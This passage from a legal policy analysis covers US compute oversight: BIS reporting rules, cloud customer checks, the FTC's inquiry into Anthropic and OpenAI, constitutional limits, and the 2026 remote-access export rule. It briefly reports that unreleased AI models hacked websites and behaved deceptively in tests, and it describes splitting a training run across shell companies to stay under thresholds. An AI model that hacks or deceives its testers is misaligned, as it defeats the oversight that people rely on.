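Notifications would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

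The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them, who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. BIS could also ask about anything else related to safety, reliability or national security. It would have had to use that power to ask about a cluster's location or capacity, because the list of required topics included neither, although the order had demanded both.

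Developers would have described their weights without handing them over. But they would also have told the government about models they had not yet begun to train, which is among the most valuable information a competitor could learn. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Act makes survey answers confidential by default.

The rule did not provide for audits, so BIS would have relied on what developers reported. Section 705 allows inspections, but after *Barlow's*, an official would probably need a warrant if the owner refused entry.

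### A hundred thousand chips

To see how large a cluster the rule had in mind, divide its threshold by the speed of one chip. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second is roughly an H100:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁵, or 100,000 chips

At the power consumption given earlier for 20,000 H100s, such a cluster would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling.

A cluster just large enough to be reportable would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed. A much smaller cluster can therefore perform a reportable training run. The 40,000 H100s in the earlier example have only about 40% of the capacity that would make the cluster itself reportable, yet they reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The developer would have to report the run, but the owner of the chips would not have to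 report the cluster, so BIS would have no second account to compare with the developer's.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depends on how precisely they calculate. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers can do some training in 8 bits. The proposed rule excluded "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros, but did not specify a number of bits. If 8-bit operations count, about 50,000 H100s reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16 bits, so about 45,000 would be enough.

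BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and it expected to update the thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to them on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but it is useful for deciding whom to question because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

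A more practical weakness is that the rule counted operations per training run. Developers build a model in stages, starting with a long initial run, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. The rule defined all of these stages as training but did not specify whether to add their operations together. A developer could have kept each stage below 10²⁶ operations and argued that it had nothing to report.

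### Penalties

The proposed rule set no penalties of its own. Under the Act, wilfully failing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000. The 90-day run on 40,000 chips uses about 86 million chip-hours, which would cost some $170 million at $2 an hour. Even the higher fine is only about 0.1% of that. The threat of prison matters more, because it falls on the people who decide whether to report. But prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was wilful, which would be hard if a plausible reading of the rule supported the company.

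### Is watching AI developers "national defence"?

BIS based its legal case on military use. Manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI, and more capable models could improve all these products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS added that hostile states or terrorists might use the models, so it also needed the results of model tests on biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication.

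The Act's wording supports BIS's authority to require reports. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security, and section 705 expressly mentions reports and record-keeping. The section does not limit BIS to a single round of questions or to wartime.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised the order for drawing its reporting power from a Cold War law while also addressing broader "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

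Grabow's complaint is about subsidies, which are a different power from surveys, so it does not settle whether this survey was lawful. A narrower but more troublesome objection is that Section 705 lets the government gather information in order to carry out the Act, and the Act does not let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set safety standards for AI models. Yet when BIS announced the rule, it said the information would be vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". A company could have quoted that sentence in court as evidence that BIS was using a survey to supervise an industry it had no power to supervise.

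BIS could have answered that asking companies about safety tests does not require them to run any, since a company that had run none could comply by saying so. This is a good answer as long as companies face no consequences for unsatisfactory replies.

Opponents might also have invoked the major questions doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. BIS estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. That is a small burden for companies of this size, but a court might focus on the industry's importance instead.

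The cluster reports had the strongest legal basis, because industrial surveys are meant to measure an industry's capacity. The indefinite demand for safety results was more vulnerable to legal challenge. No court ruled on either requirement before the order was revoked.

Developers also have reason to care which law the government uses. A developer that reports a planned model six months ahead under the Defense Production Act is informing a customer that may later try to order it to supply that model. According to the proposed rule, the government "must be ready to take actions" to make models available to the defence industry, and other parts of the Act allow it to compel supply. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic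 ultimatum*).

### What replaced the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the reporting rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The revocation did not change section 705, so any president could order a new survey while the Act is in force. But the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists a few provisions that are exempt from expiry, and the survey power is not among them. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set out an extension to 11 December 2026, and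 Congress extended the Act in the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. A permanent reporting duty would depend on a law that Congress has lately renewed for a few months at a time.

No published federal rule has since revived the general duty to report large training runs and domestic clusters. The Trump administration has mostly preferred agreements with the companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, told companies to notify the government immediately of safety incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force plans an early warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks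 that get a model to ignore its safeguards), but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Unlike this incident reporting, Biden's order required companies to report large training runs even when nothing went wrong.

The administration may be collecting more information in private. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the administration's arrangement for vetting AI models as a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government asks about compute.

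One of several narrower ideas before Congress is a bipartisan Senate bill that would create reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). That requirement would reveal details of a company's research that a count of operations does not, but it is only a proposal.

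California has come closest to a replacement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency-services office, and send it regular summaries of certain risk assessments. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. California's law uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but does not require them to report how much compute they used or where their clusters are.

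### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began its inquiry because unreleased AI models had hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests, not because of concerns about chips. On 30 September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating both companies. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a form of administrative subpoena.

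Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and records of the companies' privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Neither article mentions a request for compute records.

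The choice of documents follows from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Investigators are interested in marketing because they can compare what a company advertised about safety with what its engineers knew.

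Chip records could be relevant to such a case. Suppose a developer had told customers that it had stopped training a dangerous model. Its cluster logs would help show whether that was true, and the FTC could reasonably ask for them. If the developer had said nothing about the model, the FTC would find it much harder to explain how a training run concerned consumers.

A company that objects to an FTC demand must first meet with the agency's staff, and many disputes end there with a shorter list of documents or a later deadline. It can then petition the commission to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The commission that issued the demand also decides the petition. Petitions usually become public, which may deter a company that wants to keep the investigation private.

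If the company loses and still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC cannot fine the company itself, and the company faces punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the judge. The court proceeding gives the company the chance for review that the Los Angeles hotel owners lacked in *Patel*. Judges generally apply the lenient test from *Morton Salt*, but companies occasionally do better by showing that the agency had an improper motive. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to the watchdog group Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism, and the FTC appealed.

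Motive could matter here too, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force concerned with national security. That second job does not expand the FTC's power over consumer protection.

Even a successful investigation would be a poor substitute for regular checks on chip use. An investigation starts after someone suspects a company, so a developer that has attracted no attention isn't questioned. It covers the named companies and perhaps some of their partners, while most AI compute is elsewhere. Investigators also learn about events after the fact, often months later, from a company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit. An agency needs a series of earlier reports to compare with the latest one in order to notice that 40,000 chips are missing from a developer's account of its work.

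When the FTC investigates a company and settles the case, it often requires regular outside assessments for many years. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement, for instance, required them for 20 years. A settlement with an AI developer might similarly require an assessor to examine the developer's safeguards, and perhaps its cluster logs, but it would not bind the developer's competitors.

The FTC has a better tool in Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require annual or special reports from companies even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including the terms on which developers got their compute. A yearly version of that inquiry would be much like the BIS rule. The FTC would need approval from the White House budget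 office to put the same questions to ten or more companies. It would also have to justify the questions on competition or consumer protection grounds, which would be much easier for questions about the price of compute than for questions about the location of a cluster.

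## Making cloud companies identify customers and report training runs: the 2024 US proposal

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed on 29 January 2024, would have made American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were and report any that trained a large AI model. The Defense Production Act rule, proposed later that year, would have collected similar information from AI developers rather than from the companies that rent out chips.

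The proposal combined two executive orders with different aims. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can get a court order. Trump's order called for identity checks and let the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts from countries or people that abuse American servers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

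The identity checks would have applied no matter how little computing a customer used, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. They would have covered a foreign student on a free trial as well as a foreign AI company renting 50,000 chips.

### Who had to check whom

The duties would have applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", who rent out processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. The proposal covered American resellers but not foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so a customer turned away by a company in Virginia could have tried its subsidiary in Ireland.

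BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers the main providers, and the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider had to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the places where it would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
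- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

If the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The provider could check all this with documents or in other ways, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew the customer's true identity. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Providers had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

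The proposal did not require providers to verify American customers, but a provider can't tell who is American without asking. In its explanation, BIS says that providers would collect the basic details from every prospective customer, while the text of the proposed rule requires them only from foreign ones. If the explanation is right, an American renting a server for a hobby website would have had to hand over much the same details as a foreign AI company.

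### When a provider had to report a training run

Under the proposal, a provider would have 15 days to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, BIS planned to publish technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, and to treat any model that met them as covered.

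Until BIS did so, Executive Order 14110 set two default conditions for reporting. The training run had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and take place on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The earlier example of 40,000 H100s running for 90 days meets only the first condition, so a provider would not have had to report it.

In the proposal's simplest example of a reportable transaction, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. A project that is too small to report at first also becomes reportable if changes during training make the model qualify.

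AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists what a provider's report would have to contain: the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and completion dates, and the chip model. The provider would also have to describe how the weights were protected and report any incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to weights or source code. It could find the dates and chips in its own records, but it would probably have to ask the customer about security.

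These reports would not have included American developers, so BIS could not have used them to check what those developers reported under the Defense Production Act rule.

The penalties were much heavier than under the Defense Production Act. IEEPA allows a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The 90-day run on 40,000 chips would cost about $170 million, so the penalty would be about $340 million. Wilful violators also faced a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

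### What became of the proposal

BIS has not finalised the rule. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) reported that the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training-run reports. He left in place his own Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identity checks, so BIS could still finalise those, but it would probably need a new order to require the reports.

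BIS has since approached cloud computing through export controls. In November 2026 it began requiring a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, not on what the customer trains.

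### Why go through the provider

Five days before Biden signed his order, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the case for this approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI Through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Governments already rely on banks to check their customers, because a few thousand banks are easier to supervise than millions of depositors. Cloud computing is even more concentrated. Cloud providers can also respond more precisely than export controls allow. A chip is hard to recover once it has left the country, but a provider can quickly cut off one customer while still serving the rest.

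Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four jobs a provider could do for a regulator: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing the rules by refusing service. Providers already keep most of these records for billing.

Egan and Heim wanted the checks to start only above a compute threshold, which the government would revise as the technology changed. Their scheme would cover far fewer people than BIS's proposal, which would have had providers collect card numbers and log every visit even for customers renting a single server. Such records reveal nothing useful about advanced AI. BIS wanted them to combat hacking, so a law concerned only with AI chips could exempt small customers.

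### What a bill reveals

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the customer achieves 40% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is an upper limit on the compute used to train any model the customer built from scratch on those chips in that time. The bill gives the number of chips and the hours, but the 40% is an assumption. At 100%, which no real training run achieves, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵.

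Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the American one of 10²⁶. The provider could therefore tell from the invoice alone that the customer had not done a training run of the size in Biden's order. However, training in 8-bit precision would double the estimate to 4 × 10²⁵. The customer might also have partly trained the model elsewhere, in which case the bill would cover only the last part of the work.

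A large bill is harder to interpret than a small one. About 48,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in the same 60 days, but they might have spent the whole time answering a chatbot's users rather than training a model. The bill would give the provider little more than a good reason to ask the customer about it.

### Splitting the work

When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents said that identity checks would fail because skilled hackers could evade them. This objection is serious for small accounts, which a hacker can open with a stolen card, but weaker for large training runs. At $2 per chip-hour, the run on 10,000 chips costs about $29 million, which is too much to charge to a stolen card. A developer trying to hide its identity would be more likely to use a shell company, which is why the proposal called for information about beneficial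 owners.

A developer could also divide the work among several accounts. In banking, splitting a cash deposit of more than $10,000 into smaller ones to avoid a report is called structuring. If five shell companies each rented 10,000 chips for 60 days, each account would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and look unremarkable, but together they would reach 10²⁶.

A provider that hosts all five accounts has a fair chance of noticing. Chips that train a single model have to exchange data constantly over fast links, so five supposedly unrelated customers would need machines close together and would send one another enormous amounts of traffic. The ownership records might also connect them, although someone who owned 20% of each company would appear there only if they also had substantial control.

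If a developer split a training run across five providers, each would see an ordinary customer and report nothing. This evasion will become easier as developers get better at training across distant sites. BIS could add up the developer's total compute only if providers reported customers well below the threshold. The government would then have a list of who rents how much compute across the industry, including many companies doing nothing of interest to it.

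### Is the cloud company searching for the government?

Lisa Lu, then a law student at Stanford, examined schemes of this kind in *Compute Monitoring*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Lu (2025) concludes that the government can constitutionally require providers to report usage figures, but faces constitutional problems if it demands the contents of encrypted files or a way to decrypt them. The conclusion is sound, though parts of the argument are weaker than others.

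The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If a provider looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and then goes to the police, the amendment does not apply. If it looks mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent. Some appeals courts decide this by asking whether officials knew about the search and whether the company meant to assist them, while others ask whether the law compelled the search.

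The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), unrelated to the bank case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for known images, because no law required the scanning. Lu argues that BIS's proposal falls in the same category because it required providers to report what they knew, not to monitor anyone.

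The proposal would have pressed cloud providers to look for reportable training runs. BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and would have inferred such awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. Providers would also have had to describe to BIS each year the tools they used to detect reportable runs, so a provider with no such tools would have had to disclose that. The law firm Akin Gump therefore described the proposal as imposing monitoring duties. The law on child abuse images expressly provides that companies need not search for them, but BIS included no such provision.

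BIS also offered to exempt some providers from the identity checks, partly in return for "voluntary cooperation with law enforcement". Offers like this can support an argument that the Fourth Amendment applies to searches by private companies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Amendment applied to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require. It did so because the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted to see the results.

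Even so, a provider's status as a government agent matters only if the provider examines something that the Fourth Amendment protects. A provider could probably have complied with a pure compute threshold by adding up chip-hours, which only requires reading its own invoices. BIS also planned to define the covered models itself, through published technical conditions, which weakens Lu's other worry that providers would have had to judge what their customers' models could do. But if BIS had chosen conditions that depended on the training data, providers would have had to examine that data, and Lu's concern would have been justified.

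If a provider's software flagged a suspicious training run and an official then opened the underlying data without a warrant, the legality of that search might depend on which court heard the case. Without a warrant, officials may generally repeat a private search but not go beyond it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed similar searches without one.

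### Encrypted files and ordinary bills

A customer who claims that the government searched its data must show that it expected privacy and that this expectation was reasonable. Encrypting the data easily shows that the customer expected privacy. Lu argues that it also helps show the expectation was reasonable, because encryption resembles locking a briefcase, and courts have long protected locked containers. In 2009, a federal court in Texas compared encrypted files to opaque containers. Confidential computing strengthens the comparison, since the customer has paid for hardware designed to keep even the provider out.

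Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer-crime law, had argued the opposite in 2001. He held that encryption is more like writing a letter in code or in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment controls how the government obtains a message but lets officials try to understand one they have lawfully obtained. On similar reasoning, courts have allowed investigators to piece together shredded documents from a suspect's rubbish. Lu replies that people can guess a code or learn a language but can't guess a good encryption key, so encryption shuts them out instead of slowing them down. Other critics of Kerr point out that people who throw papers away have abandoned them.

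The two views lead to different results in fewer cases than one might expect. Kerr claims only that encryption adds no protection, not that encrypted files have less protection than other files. If files stored on a rented server are private in the first place, an agency that wants a developer's weights from that server needs a warrant on either view. The views differ when the agency has already lawfully obtained an encrypted copy, perhaps on a disk from a smuggler's warehouse, and wants to break the encryption. Kerr's view would allow this, while Lu's might require a further warrant.

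The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Chatrie* makes the dispute even less important, because a developer can now argue that its files on a rented server are private whether or not it encrypted them. The ruling does not affect Kerr's narrower point, since the Court did not consider whether decryption is itself a search.

Usage figures have less protection than contents because the provider records them to run its business. The telephone company in *Smith v. Maryland* likewise recorded the numbers a caller dialled but not the conversation. Lower courts have since treated internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails like dialled numbers. Lu would extend this treatment to compute purchases and usage logs, and *Chatrie* gives little reason to disagree.

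This distinction would have protected only part of what BIS wanted. Lu describes the proposed report as covering the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, which matches BIS's summary. The text of the proposal also covered security practices and past thefts of weights. Invoices don't contain that information, and a customer that had told its provider about a theft in confidence could object more strongly to disclosing it than to disclosing a bill.

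### Terms of service as consent

A search is lawful if the person freely consents to it, so the government might argue that customers consent by accepting a cloud company's terms. Courts disagree about this. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented to a search by accepting terms that let Microsoft inspect and disclose files. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that an internet company's contractual right to look at emails did not end the customer's privacy interest in them. Similarly, a hotel guest keeps Fourth Amendment rights in a room that cleaners may enter.

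A New York federal court took a middle position in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014). It held that one company's passing mention of the police did not establish consent, but that another's clear warning that it would actively help them did. Lu observes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google tell cloud customers that they control their own data, and that none says it will monitor content for law enforcement. Their current terms would therefore be poor evidence of consent.

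Providers could change their terms, however, and the proposal required them to tell customers about the disclosure of identifying information. Courts sometimes discount consent to terms of service because hardly anyone reads them, and Kerr argues that such terms should not count as consent at all. The argument about unread terms is weaker for a company that spends $29 million on chips and has lawyers to negotiate the contract. That company has a better objection if the government makes every provider insist on the same clause, because the company can then refuse only by giving up American cloud computing.

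### When a report or a backdoor becomes compelled speech

The cloud company may also have a claim of its own under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Lu applies the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. Under that test, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

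A statement that a customer used 48,000 chips for 60 days easily passes, but saying that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks is an opinion, and a provider that can't see the encrypted data has little basis for it. A 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling gives some support for this distinction. It blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. BIS could have kept the reports factual by asking only whether a training run met numerical conditions.

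Lu makes the more ambitious claim that the government would be compelling speech if it made providers write software to decrypt customers' data. Apple took this position in the 2016 iPhone dispute, which ended without a ruling. Lu relies on cases from around 2000, including *Junger v. Daley*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code is a way of expressing ideas. Cloud companies also publicly promise their customers privacy, so a backdoor would force them to act against their stated views. A court that accepted this argument would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A backdoor into every customer's data would almost certainly fail that test, because only a handful of customers train large models.

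A cloud company would have difficulty getting a court to apply strict scrutiny to a backdoor requirement. The programmers in the older cases wanted to publish code for other people to read. Nobody would read a cloud company's backdoor, and courts often distinguish code that communicates from code that only performs a function. Many laws also dictate how companies build their products. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that officials with a court order can listen to calls, and no court has struck that down as compelled speech. But Congress did not require those companies to decrypt calls for which they held no key. A cloud company would have a stronger practical argument than a constitutional one, since a spy could also use the government's backdoor to steal weights.

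None of this was a reason to reject BIS's proposal, which did not require anyone to decrypt anything.

### The Stored Communications Act

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 creates a more immediate problem for reports on training runs. It applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes cloud computing well. The Act may not apply to a provider that builds a data centre for one developer under a private contract, because that is arguably not a service to the public.

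The Act distinguishes contents from records about the customer. Apart from listed exceptions, a provider may not voluntarily disclose contents to anyone. It may give records, such as billing details, to other private companies, but generally not to the government. Exceptions apply if the customer consents, if the provider needs to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. Unless an exception applied, a cloud company that noticed an unusually large training run could not volunteer the customer's name to BIS.

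The Act matters more because these customers are foreign. After *Verdugo-Urquidez*, many of them may have no Fourth Amendment rights, although that case concerned property abroad, so a foreign company with files on a server in Virginia has a somewhat better claim to them. The Act's protection does not depend on citizenship. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act protected an Indian citizen's emails on a server in the United States.

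To obtain information that a provider may not volunteer, officials have to follow the Act's procedures:

- For contents, they normally need a warrant.
- For basic details, a subpoena is enough. These include the customer's name, address, network addresses, session times, type of service and means of payment.
- For other records, such as detailed usage logs, they generally need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.

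BIS's proposed identity checks fitted this system. Providers would have had to collect details that closely match those a subpoena can reach, and the records would have stayed with the provider until an investigator asked for them. Detailed usage logs are harder for a regulator to get. Training a large model is not a crime, so there may be no criminal investigation to cite. It is also unclear whether a total of chip-hours counts as one of the basic details that a subpoena can reach.

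The training-run reports were hard to reconcile with the Stored Communications Act. Providers would have sent BIS a customer's name, payment details and plans automatically, without a subpoena or court order, and the Act has no general exception for reports that a regulation requires. BIS could have replied that IEEPA separately authorises the president to demand reports about foreign transactions. No court has decided which statute would prevail, but the Stored Communications Act is later and more specific. Congress evidently thought an exception was necessary for reports of child sexual abuse images, because it wrote one into the Act.

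Congress could do the same for training runs above a fixed compute threshold. Without new legislation, BIS might ask for reports in two stages. A provider would first report that an unnamed foreign customer had passed the threshold, and BIS would then subpoena the name, if it had statutory authority. This would give the customer little anonymity, since very few companies rent 48,000 chips at a time. But BIS would have to justify each request for a name, and the provider would keep the customer's payment details to itself until BIS did so.

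## Licences for overseas data centres: the November 2026 US rule

A company that wants a US export licence must answer the government's questions before it gets its chips. BIS needs no warrant or subpoena to ask them, and it can reject an applicant whose answers are poor. The foreign data centre agrees to the checks because it wants the chips. For chips that leave the United States, licensing therefore avoids much of the legal trouble that surrounded BIS's 2024 proposals.

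The exporter applies for the licence and names the buyer, the company that will finally receive the goods (the "ultimate consignee") and whoever will use them. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and may grant the licence with conditions, such as reports on deliveries, limits on resale or access for inspectors. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS inspect a site before it decides on the application and after the goods arrive. Breaking a condition violates the Act, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

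The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let a data centre be approved in advance as a trusted customer and then receive chips without a new licence for each shipment. In return, the operator had to describe its security and its customers and agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

These powers apply outside the United States. US export law covers most advanced AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because the factory depends on American technology. Sending a chip on from Singapore to China is a "reexport", and changing its user or use within Malaysia can be an "in-country transfer". Either may need its own licence. But the bargain works only on operators who need more American chips, so it will weaken if Chinese chips become good substitutes.

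### Renting as well as buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion. BIS held then, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud.

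The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the rental service. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to give "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, of which China matters most here.

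The control applies to data centres "wherever located", so it covers one in Finland or Brazil that has a Chinese customer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly described the control as limited to data centres in the embargoed countries.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

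TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the size of the cluster:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the figure is about 330 chips. Using TPP also removes the Defense Production Act rule's uncertainty about precision. An H100 is faster on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because each 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

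The threshold is very low compared with those in Biden's order. Running at a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 15 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. They draw roughly one megawatt before cooling and would cost about $13 million a year to rent at $2 per chip per hour. The rule will therefore apply to many Chinese customers who rent too little computing power to train a leading model, including some who only run finished models.

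The rule adds together a customer's chips across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads over a network, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among such buildings. The rule also counts chips built into foreign-made servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule without first asking for comments, as the 2018 Act allows, and it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise it. Some shipments already in transit had a 30-day grace period. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) makes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

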